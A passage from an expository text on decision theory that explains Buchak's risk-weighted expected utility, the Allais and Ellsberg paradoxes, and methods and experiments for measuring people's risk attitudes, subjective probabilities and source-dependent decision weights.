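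Cardinal utility can be derived even when the agent's beliefs aren't probabilities. *Derivation of a cardinal utility through a weak trade-off consistency requirement* (2014) presents a theorem that a weaker form of tradeoff consistency determines utility up to the choice of zero point and unit, without assuming that any event has a known probability. The theorem generalizes an earlier model in which the agent gives the two outcomes of a simple bet weights that need not be probabilities.

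For agents like Olga, the most useful weakening applies the condition only to comonotonic acts, meaning acts whose outcomes put the states in the same order from worse to better. Her conflicting answers about the coin came from comparing gambles in which heads was the worse side with gambles in which it was the better side. The restricted condition excludes such comparisons, and Olga satisfies it.

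## Separating attitude to risk from belief

Olga's choices between comonotonic gambles reveal her utility for money, but not her beliefs. If rain has little weight in her decisions, she may doubt that it will rain, or she may dislike risk. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a decision rule that separates doubt from dislike of risk, and states conditions under which an agent's choices determine both.

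### Risk aversion as diminishing utility

Many people would rather have $50 than a coin toss between $100 and nothing. If such a person maximizes expected utility and thinks the coin is fair, then u($50) is greater than half of u($0) plus half of u($100), which rearranges to

u($50) − u($0) > u($100) − u($50)

The formula contains only probabilities and utilities, and the probabilities here are one half each, so the observer has to conclude that the first $50 matters more to this person than the second. More generally, an expected utility maximizer who never prefers a gamble to its average payout must have a *concave* utility function, meaning each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

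Buchak describes two people who both take the $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. An observer who assumes that both maximize expected utility gives them both a concave utility function, and so makes the same mistake about Bob as about Olga.

Some philosophers would deny that this is a mistake. On the view that Buchak calls constructivism, utility just is the quantity whose average the agent maximizes, so Bob's own account of how much he enjoys money doesn't count against the observer's. One preference can't refute this view, but a set of preferences that no utility function fits would be a problem for it. The economist Maurice Allais published such a set in 1953.

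### The Allais choices

Allais's example consists of two separate choices:

- a 10% chance of $5 million, or an 11% chance of $1 million
- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

According to Buchak, most people take the 10% chance of $5 million in one case and the certain $1 million in the other. In the first case, they will probably win nothing anyway, so they give up little by accepting a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize, whereas in the second they would have to give up a guaranteed $1 million.

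If the utility of $0 is zero, an expected utility maximizer who takes a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million must have 0.1u($5m) > 0.11u($1m), so $5 million must have more than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million. Taking the certain $1 million means that u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.1u($5m), so $5 million must have less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million. No utility function can meet both requirements.

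### Rabin's calibration argument

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that concave utility also explains caution about small bets poorly. Suppose an expected utility maximizer with concave utility would turn down a coin toss to win $11 or lose $10, whatever their wealth. Rabin proved that this person must also turn down every coin toss that could lose $100, no matter how much it could win. In *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (2022), Balter, Chau and Schweizer simplified the proof and lowered the $100 to $88.

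Turning down the small bet means that the next $11 is worth no more to this person than the last $10 they already have. Because utility is concave, that $10 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $11 they have. So each successive $11 of wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it.

Let v be the value of the next $11. All the money the person could ever win is then worth at most

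v(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11v

As wealth falls, successive $11 steps are worth at least 1.1v, 1.21v and so on. Eight steps, or $88, are together worth at least 12.6v. The agent would therefore lose more utility by losing $88 than it could gain from any prize.

Olga would also refuse the small bet, since she values it at −10 + ¼ × 21, or −$4.75. But she would risk $88 on a coin toss that could win her more than $264, which is cautious without being absurd. This suggests that attitudes to risk like Olga's could explain Rabin's example. However, Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, proved that similar arguments apply to theories other than expected utility. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin’s paradox*, object that this proof relies on an unrealistic assumption about how people treat other risks they already face.

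Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested the explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam. When they offered a coin toss that won €11 or lost €10, 88% refused. They then measured what chance of the better prize each student treated as one half when making decisions. The average was 63%. If students refused because they underweighted the chance of winning, most should have accepted the bet once it gave them this higher chance, but 74% still refused. When the correction allowed gains and losses to have different weights, 87% refused.

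Losses mattered about twice as much to the students as gains of the same size, and Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that this *loss aversion* is the only cause of the paradox. A further comparison supports their conclusion. When the students had just received money and could lose €10 in the bet, 78% chose the safe option. When the experimenters described the same kind of choice without losses, 62% did. Rabin's argument is therefore evidence against expected utility, but only weak evidence for an attitude to risk like Olga's. The Allais choices are better evidence for such an attitude because they involve no losses.

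### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's rule starts from another way of calculating expected utility. Begin with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent will get at least that much. Then go up through the outcomes one at a time, and add each increase in utility multiplied by the probability of getting at least that outcome. *Risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU, changes only the multipliers:

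REU(g) = u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The outcomes run from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The *risk function* r turns each of these probabilities into a weight between 0 and 1. It satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p for every p, REU is the same as expected utility.

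Buchak gives the example of a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. Suppose Olga's risk function is r(p) = p², so r(1/2) = 1/4. Her utility is linear in money, so the calculation can be in dollars.

| Part of the payout | Chance of getting it | Added to expected utility | Added to Olga's REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first $1 | 1 | $1 | $1 |
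| The next $1 | 1/2 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| The next $2 | 1/4 | $0.50 | $0.125 |
| Total | | $2 | $1.375 |

The same calculation gives each outcome a decision weight. Olga's weights are 0.75 for $1, 0.1875 for $2 and 0.0625 for $4. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that an outcome's weight under REU depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

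Olga's risk function is *convex*, meaning that it gets steeper as the probability rises. Raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the prize's weight, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. Buchak holds that risk aversion, properly understood, is this convexity rather than the shape of the utility function. An agent with a *concave* risk function instead gives extra weight to the best outcomes.

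With r(p) = p², both Allais choices make sense for anyone who values $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. Olga values it five times as much, so she would not make both choices; she would give up the certain $1 million. The two choices require only that r(0.11) − r(0.1) is less than 1 − r(0.99). A function could satisfy that without being convex everywhere, although Buchak writes that only a convex risk function fits the choices.

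The economist John Quiggin published the same kind of formula in 1982 for gambles with known probabilities. Buchak's version uses the agent's own probabilities, so an observer also has to work out those probabilities.

### Four choices about a coin

Petra thinks a coin is fair and values every dollar equally. Her r(1/2) is 1/3, so when she evaluates a bet on the coin, she gives the better outcome a weight of 1/3 and the worse outcome a weight of 2/3. Quentin also values every dollar equally, but he maximizes expected utility and thinks the coin has a 1/3 chance of landing tails.

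Buchak uses four comparisons to show what is distinctive about agents like Petra. In the table, ∼ means the agent is indifferent, and ≺ means the agent prefers the gamble on the right.

| Buchak's comparison | Petra's values | Quentin's values |
|---|---|---|
| (heads, $10; tails, $150) ∼ (heads, $0; tails, $170) | ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 150 = $56.67, and ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 170 = $56.67 | $56.67 and $56.67 |
| (heads, $110; tails, $150) ∼ (heads, $100; tails, $170) | ⅔ × 110 + ⅓ × 150 = $123.33, and ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 170 = $123.33 | $123.33 and $123.33 |
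| (heads, $10; tails, $50) ∼ (heads, $0; tails, $70) | ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 50 = $23.33, and ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 70 = $23.33 | $23.33 and $23.33 |
| (heads, $110; tails, $50) ≺ (heads, $100; tails, $70) | ⅓ × 110 + ⅔ × 50 = $70, and ⅓ × 100 + ⅔ × 70 = $80 | ⅔ × 110 + ⅓ × 50 = $90, and ⅔ × 100 + ⅓ × 70 = $90 |

Petra's values produce all four preferences. Quentin's values produce the three indifferences, but he is also indifferent between the last two gambles, whereas Petra would pay up to $10 to have the one on the right.

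Tails pays more than heads in all the gambles that Petra and Quentin value alike. More gambles of that kind wouldn't help the observer, because Petra's weights for heads and tails would always equal Quentin's probabilities. Köbberling and Wakker state the general result that, among acts that rank the states in the same order, an agent with weights like Petra's chooses exactly like an expected utility maximizer whose probabilities are those weights. The observer therefore can't use such acts to distinguish pessimism about tails from aversion to risk.

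We can tell Petra and Quentin apart by making heads the better side. Quentin's belief about the coin doesn't change, but Petra's extra weight moves from heads to tails. A simpler test is to let each of them choose a side and win $100 if the coin lands on it. Quentin picks heads, while Petra has no preference.

Like Olga, Petra violates the unrestricted form of Tradeoff Consistency. An extra $10 on heads makes up for $20 less on tails when heads is the worse side, but for only $5 less on tails when heads is the better side. Buchak compares this to views about distributing money between people. Someone might approve of taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not of taking $20 from the poorest to give $10 to the richest.

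An agent whose beliefs shift could also make all of Petra's choices. Such an agent gives heads a probability of two-thirds whenever heads would be bad for them, and gives tails the same probability whenever tails would be bad. The observer needs a reason to attribute a stable probability to Petra before reading her choices as showing one belief and one attitude to risk.

### The two lists of conditions

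Buchak's theorem for REU combines results by Köbberling and Wakker with results by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. Most of its conditions also appear in the corresponding theorem for expected utility.

| Condition | Expected utility | REU | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Yes | Yes | A complete ranking of acts, without circles |
| State-wise dominance | Yes | Yes | Better outcomes make an act better |
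| Preference richness | Yes | Yes | Enough outcomes for exact indifferences |
| Small event continuity | Yes | Yes | Events small enough to measure probabilities exactly |
| Archimedean axiom | For all acts | For comonotonic acts | No outcome is infinitely better than another |
| Tradeoff Consistency | For all acts | For comonotonic acts | Utility |
| Strong Comparative Probability | Follows from the rest | Yes | A stable probability for each event |

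Small event continuity corresponds to Savage's sixth axiom, which says that the states can be divided so finely that changing the outcome on any one piece does not reverse a strict preference. Buchak includes it in both lists of axioms, although Köbberling and Wakker's theorem for expected utility does not assume it.

### What Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency yields

Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of states in which one act pays more in the first state and the other pays more in the second. A gamble that pays $50 on heads and $0 on tails is comonotonic with one that pays $100 on heads and $99 on tails, but not with one that pays $0 on heads and $50 on tails. A sure $70 is comonotonic with all three. The two states of a coin toss can be ordered in two ways, and three events can be ordered in six.

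*Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency* applies the usual rule only when the four acts that establish a relation between two improvements all rank the states in the same order. Petra's first two indifferences meet this requirement, so they correctly show that getting $10 instead of $0 and getting $110 instead of $100 are equal improvements. The last two comparisons in the table mix gambles with different rankings, so the condition doesn't require them to agree. The condition still compares improvements measured under different rankings. If equal steps in utility under one ranking were unequal under another, the agent would have no single utility function.

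Köbberling and Wakker prove a theorem that uses this condition and assumes nothing about probability. They start from their expected utility theorem that assumes solvability instead of continuity, and replace Tradeoff Consistency and the Archimedean axiom with the comonotonic versions. An agent who satisfies the resulting axioms maximizes *Choquet expected utility*, a rule that Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed in the 1980s. It has the same form as REU, but replaces r(p(E)) with a weight W(E) assigned directly to each event E. W assigns 0 to the impossible event and 1 to the certain one, and an event never has less weight than any part of it.

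If two or more states can affect the agent's choices under at least one ranking, those choices determine W exactly, and utility up to its zero point and unit. They don't necessarily determine any beliefs. Petra's W(heads) and W(tails) are both 1/3, which add up to less than one. Suppose someone else has W(rain) = 0.25 and W(dry) = 0.5. These weights fit a belief that rain has a probability of 0.3, with r(0.3) = 0.25 and r(0.7) = 0.5, but they fit a belief of 0.45 equally well, with r(0.45) = 0.25 and r(0.55) = 0.5.

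### What Strong Comparative Probability adds

Some Choquet agents have no stable probabilities. Ellsberg's 1961 paper also describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win $100 on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Weights of 1/3 for red, 1/4 for black, 7/12 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow fit these preferences. No probabilities fit, because red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

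*Strong Comparative Probability* excludes this pattern. Take two events E₁ and E₂ that can't both happen, a better prize x′ and a worse prize x, and any act g that settles what the agent gets otherwise. Suppose the agent finds

(E₁, x′; E₂, x; otherwise g)

at least as good as

(E₁, x; E₂, x′; otherwise g)

The agent must then still want the better prize on E₁ when any other pair of prizes replaces x′ and x, and any other act h replaces g. People who switch from betting on red to betting on black when yellow starts to pay violate this condition.

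The condition is similar to Savage's fourth axiom, which is about bets and which Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, call independence of beliefs from tastes. That axiom allows only the prizes to change, since Savage could rely on his sure-thing principle to make the rest of the act irrelevant. Machina and Schmeidler introduced the stronger condition in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, which derives probabilities without assuming or implying expected utility.

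An observer can now say that E₁ is at least as probable as E₂ if the agent would put the better prize on E₁. Small event continuity supplies small events to compare, which lets the observer turn this ranking into exact probabilities. Two equally probable events must have the same weight W, because the agent doesn't mind which one to bet on. An event's weight therefore depends only on its probability, and the risk function r converts the probability into the weight. Petra is indifferent between betting on heads and on tails, so each has a probability of 1/2. Each has a weight of 1/3, so r(1/2) = 1/3.

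This doesn't rule out an agent whose beliefs shift with the stakes. If those beliefs shifted by exactly the amounts given by Petra's risk function, the agent would make the same choices as Petra. Buchak treats p as the belief because it ranks events the way the agent bets on them, whatever else is at stake. That is a good reason, but it concerns how to interpret the choices, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't strengthen it.

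### The theorem

Buchak proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all seven conditions maximizes risk-weighted expected utility (REU) for exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. So if the conditions hold and REU is the correct model of the agent, its choices identify its beliefs, its attitude to risk, and the relative sizes of its differences in utility.

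The seven conditions together are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary, because an agent could maximize REU while having too few outcomes to satisfy preference richness. Buchak states that if preferences are rich, any agent who maximizes REU with a continuous risk function r satisfies the other six conditions. Continuity matters because an agent whose r jumps from 0 to 1 at certainty cares only about the worst possible outcome. Adding a terrible outcome on even the tiniest event could then reverse a preference, which violates small event continuity.

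The risk function r also has to be strictly increasing, as assumed in *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi. If r were flat between 0.4 and 0.5, raising the chance of a prize from 0.4 to 0.5 wouldn't improve a gamble, and the agent would violate state-wise dominance.

An observer can use violations of Tradeoff Consistency to check whether a theory of this kind applies. Köbberling and Wakker show that if an agent violates the condition, but never among comonotonic gambles, a rule with weights like Petra's describes the agent. If the agent also violates it among comonotonic gambles, but only when one gamble yields a gain in some state where another yields a loss, then *prospect theory*, which has separate weights for gains and losses, applies instead.

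The Rotterdam students seem to be in this last group. A second measurement, of the chance at which a gain and a loss have equal weight, averaged 52%. It should also have averaged about 63% if one weighting function had covered both gains and losses. Reporting a single risk function for these students would be a mistake, even though the theorem guarantees a unique one for anyone who meets its conditions.

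### Whether rational agents must satisfy the unrestricted condition

Buchak's case for allowing Petra's preferences starts with how people choose means to their ends. They have to judge how much they want various things and how likely each option is to bring them about. Buchak argues that two people can agree about the value of money and about every probability, yet disagree about whether a secure moderate sum or a small chance of a large one is the better way to get what they want. Under expected utility theory, they must rank these options the same way, and Buchak thinks the theory's defenders need to explain why rationality requires this.

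The Allais choices show what is at stake. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, in which the agent draws one ticket at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| $1 million for certain | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

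In each of Allais's choices, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by Savage's sure-thing principle the agent should ignore them. The two choices are then identical, so a person who takes the 10% chance of $5 million should also turn down the certain $1 million. Buchak would reply that tickets 12 to 100 matter, because they determine whether the agent is giving up a guarantee.

Briggs (2020), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people who violate the principle can make bad decisions when they choose several times in a row, ending up with a plan that is worse in every state than another plan open to them. The Allais choices can produce this result. Suppose an agent has the risk function r(p) = p² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million. The certain $1 million then has a risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of 1, and the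 gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million has an REU of 0.9901. An agent who holds the gamble will pay a small fee to swap it for the certain $1 million.

The agent now learns whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, the gamble offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, with an REU of about 1.65, and the agent pays another small fee to swap back. On tickets 1 to 11, the agent has paid two fees and holds the original gamble. On tickets 12 to 100, it has paid one fee and gets the $1 million the gamble would have paid anyway. Keeping the gamble would have been better on every ticket.

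An agent who foresees that the second swap will be tempting can avoid this by refusing the first, or by making the first and resolving to stick to it. But an agent who already holds the certain $1 million and foresees giving in to the later swap would pay not to hear about the ticket. Paying to avoid free and relevant information is odd for a rational agent, and expected utility maximizers never have this reason to do so.

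According to Buchak, Briggs also argues that REU maximizers lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions, while Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility theory can capture their preferences after all, which it could do by redescribing the outcomes. Buchak rejects their conclusion that only expected utility maximizers are rational, but accepts that both philosophers have identified some drawbacks of REU.

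*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) makes a different objection, defending a condition called *Betweenness*, under which an agent who is indifferent between two options doesn't mind if a random device chooses between them. Olga violates it. She values a coin toss for $100 at $25, so she is indifferent between the toss and a sure $25. If another coin decides which of them she gets, she has a one-in-four chance of $100, a one-in-two chance of $25 and a one-in-four chance of nothing. Her REU for this gamble is r(3/4) × 25 + r(1/4) × 75, or $18.75, so she would give up more than $6 to avoid having a coin choose between two options she likes equally. The paper also considers expected utility too restrictive.

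The drawbacks of REU look most serious for an agent who faces many connected decisions. They don't show that someone who makes the Allais choices once has made a mistake. The disagreement also matters less to an observer measuring an agent than to someone advising one. Allowing for a risk function doesn't bias the measurement against expected utility, because an agent who maximizes expected utility will turn out to have r(p) = p. But the observer has to ask more questions, varying which state is better as well as which events the agent bets on.

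## Measuring the risk function and the probabilities step by step

Buchak's theorem guarantees that an agent who meets its conditions has exactly one probability function and one risk function, but it doesn't include a method for finding them. Neth gives a procedure that an observer can use to find them, assuming that the agent maximizes REU and that the observer already knows the agent's utilities.

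### What a betting price reveals

Neth describes Bob, whose utility is linear in money and who thinks a certain coin is fair. He will pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays one dollar on heads and nothing on tails. As with Olga, an observer who knows his utilities but assumes he maximizes expected utility will wrongly infer that he gives heads a probability of 0.1.

Suppose an REU maximizer finds a sure outcome m exactly as good as a bet that pays b if E happens and w otherwise, where b is the better prize. Then

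r(p(E)) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

For Bob, the right-hand side is 0.1, the decision weight of heads. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits this price if the observer can freely choose the risk function.

Bob would also pay 10 cents for the bet on tails. The two weights add up to only 0.2, so he isn't maximizing expected utility. But they are equal, which shows that he thinks heads and tails are equally likely. This conclusion doesn't depend on how much he dislikes risk.

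### Building a fair lottery

Bob is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails. Ramsey assumed expected utility to infer from this kind of indifference that each side has a probability of one half. Neth points out that the inference needs much weaker assumptions. Bob's indifference means that r(p(heads)) = r(p(tails)). If r is strictly increasing, it gives different probabilities different weights, so heads and tails must be equally probable. Neither bet guarantees the $100, so disliking risk gives Bob no reason to favor one of them.

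The same reasoning works for more than two events. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets, exactly one of which will win, and we ask Bob whether he would rather have $100 if ticket 1 wins or $100 if ticket 2 wins. If he is indifferent for every pair of tickets, he gives each ticket a probability of 1/10. There are 45 pairs, but indifference is transitive for an REU maximizer, so comparing ticket 1 with each of the other nine is enough. Bob's probability that one of the first k tickets wins is then k/10.

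Any ten events can serve as the tickets if exactly one of them must happen and Bob doesn't mind which he bets on. Bob doesn't have to accept a stated chance, as he would with Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel. If he thinks ticket 7 is lucky, he will prefer to bet on it, and the observer will need another lottery.

### Reading off the risk function

The observer now asks what sure sum is as good to Bob as $100 if one of the first k tickets wins. Suppose he gives these answers:

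| Winning tickets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | $1 | $2 | $4 | $6 | $10 | $17 | $28 | $44 | $68 | $100 |
| r(k/10) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1 |

Bob values money dollar for dollar, so each weight is the sure sum divided by $100. His answer for five tickets agrees with the price he gave for the coin. The tenth ticket adds 0.32 to the weight of winning, while the first adds only 0.01. The observer found this out without having to assume any formula for r.

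Ten tickets don't determine the whole function. Since r is increasing, r(0.75) must lie between 0.28 and 0.44, but the answers don't determine where. A lottery with 100 tickets would narrow the range. Neth notes that because r is continuous, its values at all the fractions k/n determine it completely, though measuring them all would take infinitely many steps.

### Recovering the probability of any event

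Once the observer has the risk function, a betting price is enough to reveal a belief. Suppose Bob values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow at $17. Rain has a weight of 0.17, which is r(0.6), so his probability of rain is 0.6. In symbols, the observer inverts r:

p(E) = r⁻¹((u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)))

If Bob values a ticket at $35, and the ticket pays $100 when his train is on time, the weight he gives to the train being on time lies between r(0.7) and r(0.8). His probability that it will be on time therefore lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

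Neth also describes a way to find the probability without inverting anything. The observer asks whether Bob would rather win $100 if the train is on time or if one of the first seven lottery tickets wins. He chooses the train, but when offered eight tickets instead of seven, he chooses the tickets. With a 100-ticket lottery, he might prefer the train to 74 tickets and 75 tickets to the train, which puts his probability between 0.74 and 0.75. A probability that is a ratio of whole numbers will match some lottery exactly. For any other probability, such as 1/√2, the observer can make the bounds as close as they like but never equal.

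Squeezing requires less of the observer than inverting r. The utilities of the prizes cancel, as they do with Anscombe and Aumann's wheel, and the shape of r doesn't matter. The observer needs utilities and sure sums only to measure the risk function, so someone who only wants to know Bob's beliefs can skip that measurement.

### What the procedure assumes

The risk function must be strictly increasing. If Bob's r were flat between 0.4 and 0.6, he would be indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails even if he gave heads a probability of 0.45, and the observer would wrongly report a probability of one half.

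This method also requires a rich supply of outcomes, as Ramsey's does, and sums of money come close to providing one. An agent who cares only about getting a house, a car or nothing may have no sure outcome exactly as good as a given bet, and Neth leaves open how to measure such agents.

The procedure also requires fair lotteries of every size. Neth admits that this is a considerable idealization, but thinks it is mild by the standards of decision theory. Such lotteries exist if the agent's probability function is countably additive (probabilities still add up over infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events) and the agent can divide every event with a positive probability into less probable ones. The procedure tests whether the agent considers a given lottery fair, but it doesn't give the observer a way to find one.

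Finally, the observer needs the utilities, which the tradeoff method can supply. Suppose Rosa finds $16 for certain as good as a gamble that pays $100 on five of the ten tickets and nothing on the others. If the observer assumes that she values money dollar for dollar, her r(1/2) is 0.16. But suppose the tradeoff method, with gauge prizes above $100, has shown that $0, $4, $16, $36, $64 and $100 are equally spaced in utility for her. Then $16 is two of the five steps from $0 to $100, and her r(1/2) is 0.4. Her risk function looked extreme in the first calculation largely because that calculation ignored the shape of her utility function.

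Wakker and Deneffe mention two shortcuts that researchers have used instead. One is to assume that people weight a chance of one half at exactly one half. The other is to assume that they weight a chance of one third at exactly one third, because studies have found that people on average give smaller chances too much weight and larger ones too little. An assumption that holds on average can still be badly wrong about a particular person, such as Bob, who weights a chance of one half at 0.1. The tradeoff method needs neither assumption.

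### Ellsberg's urns

So far the observer has measured r with lottery tickets and then applied it to rain and trains. This works only if the agent treats all these kinds of uncertainty alike. Ellsberg's three-color urn already showed that some people's preferences fit no stable probabilities, and a two-urn version shows where the measurement goes wrong.

EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The subject chooses an urn and a color, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that color.

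Many people don't mind which color they bet on in either urn, but would much rather bet on the urn with the known mix. Their indifference between colors implies that red and black each have a probability of one half in both urns. An REU maximizer would then give all four bets the weight r(1/2) and be indifferent between the urns as well. Different probabilities can't explain the preference for the known urn, because red and black would both have to be more probable there than in the unknown urn, yet in each urn the two probabilities add up to one. A different risk function can't explain it either, since any r gives equal weights to equal probabilities.

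The steps of Neth's procedure can therefore contradict each other. Suppose someone finds a bet on red from the unknown urn exactly as good as a bet on 40 tickets out of 100, and says the same about black. Inverting r and squeezing both give red a probability of 0.4, because the observer measured r with the same tickets, but swapping the colors gives 0.5.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that in situations like this nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from people's choices, even approximately. He called people's behavior "deliberate and orderly" and said they acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, likewise say that such choices violate the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

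### A separate weighting function for each source

There is a way to keep the probabilities. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, start from the fact that people are willing to swap colors within an urn but not between urns. They treat each urn as a separate *source of uncertainty*, meaning a group of events that the same mechanism generates. Within a source S, the agent has ordinary probabilities that add up to one. A *source function* w_S turns them into decision weights, so that a bet paying x if E happens and a smaller amount y otherwise has the value

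w_S(p(E))u(x) + (1 − w_S(p(E)))u(y)

If the function is the same for every source, it is r, and the agent values such bets as an REU maximizer does. The person in the last example can instead assign red a probability of 0.5 in both urns, but give it the weight r(0.5) in the known urn and the lower weight r(0.4) in the unknown one.

The theory would explain nothing if the observer could treat every event as its own source, because any set of weights would then fit. Its content comes from a condition that Abdellaoui and colleagues call *uniformity*. Within a source, events may affect the agent's choices only through their probabilities, so swapping the prizes of two equally probable events must never matter to the agent.

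### Eight colors in two urns

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this on 67 students. A known urn contained eight balls, each a different color. An unknown urn also contained eight balls in the same colors, but some colors might appear several times and others not at all. The students chose between each bet and a list of increasing sure payments, and the point where they switched showed how much the bet was worth to them. Every student played one randomly selected choice for real money.

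Uniformity held up well. In the unknown urn, bets of €25 on different sets of colors were worth about the same as long as the sets contained the same number of colors. Only one student clearly departed from this, and the experimenters excluded that student. They could therefore give a set of j colors a probability of j/8 in both urns. They estimated each student's utility from seven further bets on four colors in each urn, with various prizes. It was close to linear and didn't differ between the urns. These are the average decision weights:

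| Colors that win | Probability | Known urn | Unknown urn | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.87 | 0.75 | <0.001 |

The urns differ significantly only when the chance of winning is above one half. Ellsberg's comparison corresponds to the row with four colors, where the difference is small and just misses significance. Pessimism, a general dislike of unknown chances, would lower the weights in every row, so Abdellaoui and colleagues think there is also a second tendency, *likelihood insensitivity*. People don't distinguish enough between intermediate probabilities, so they give small ones too much weight and large ones too little, and they do this more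 when the chances are unknown. This extra insensitivity roughly cancels the extra pessimism for small probabilities, but adds to it for large ones.

A straight line fitted to each student's weights measures the two tendencies. The insensitivity index is one minus the line's slope. The pessimism index is how far the line ends below 1 at the right-hand edge, minus how far it starts above 0 at the left. Both are zero for someone who maximizes expected utility. Insensitivity averaged 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one, a significant difference. Pessimism rose from −0.08 to 0.04, which is also a significant difference, although neither figure differs significantly from zero.

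The averages also show the error an observer would make by measuring everything against known chances. The weight of six unknown colors, 0.65, lies between the weights of five and six known colors, and interpolating gives a probability of about 0.65 instead of 0.75. The same calculation for the other two colors gives about 0.19 instead of 0.25, so the two probabilities add up to 0.84 instead of 1.

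### Stock prices and temperatures

An urn with eight colors practically guarantees uniformity, because nothing distinguishes the colors. In a second experiment, with 62 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues used events outside the laboratory on May 31, 2006, about three months after the experiment. The events concerned the change in the French stock index CAC 40, the temperature in Paris, and the temperature in a remote country chosen at random for each student.

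Such events don't come in equally probable pieces, so the experimenters had to construct them. Suppose a student is indifferent between betting that Paris will be warmer than 20°C and betting that it won't. Each event then has a probability of one half. If 17°C divides the lower half into two equally attractive bets and 23°C does the same for the upper half, the three temperatures separate four equally probable events, which can serve as tickets in a fair lottery. The experimenters then divided the two outer quarters into eighths. They could check the result by asking the student to divide the range from 17°C to 23°C, which should give 20°C again.

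The answers passed such checks in five of six cases. They failed for foreign temperature among the 31 students whose choices were all hypothetical, and the experimenters left this case out of the later analysis. The probabilities for Paris closely matched the temperature records since 1900. Those for the stock index were too optimistic and overstated how often large changes occur.

The other 31 students knew that one of them would play one choice for real. These indexes describe the group's average weights:

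| Source | Insensitivity | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| French stock index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Pessimism differed significantly between sources and was higher for each of the three natural sources than for known chances. Insensitivity didn't differ significantly. Students who were more pessimistic about known chances also tended to be more pessimistic about the other sources, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.86. So a risk function measured with lottery tickets predicts well who will be more cautious about the weather or the stock market, but not how cautious they will be.

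The evidence for differences between natural sources is weaker than the evidence from the urns. It comes from about 30 people, and the hypothetical group, whose answers were noisier, showed no significant differences between sources.

Abdellaoui and colleagues regard it as a question of terminology whether these students have several attitudes to risk. They use "risk attitude" for how someone treats known probabilities, and "ambiguity attitude" for whatever changes when the probabilities are unknown. Under either terminology, a measured weighting function applies only to the source of uncertainty it was measured for.

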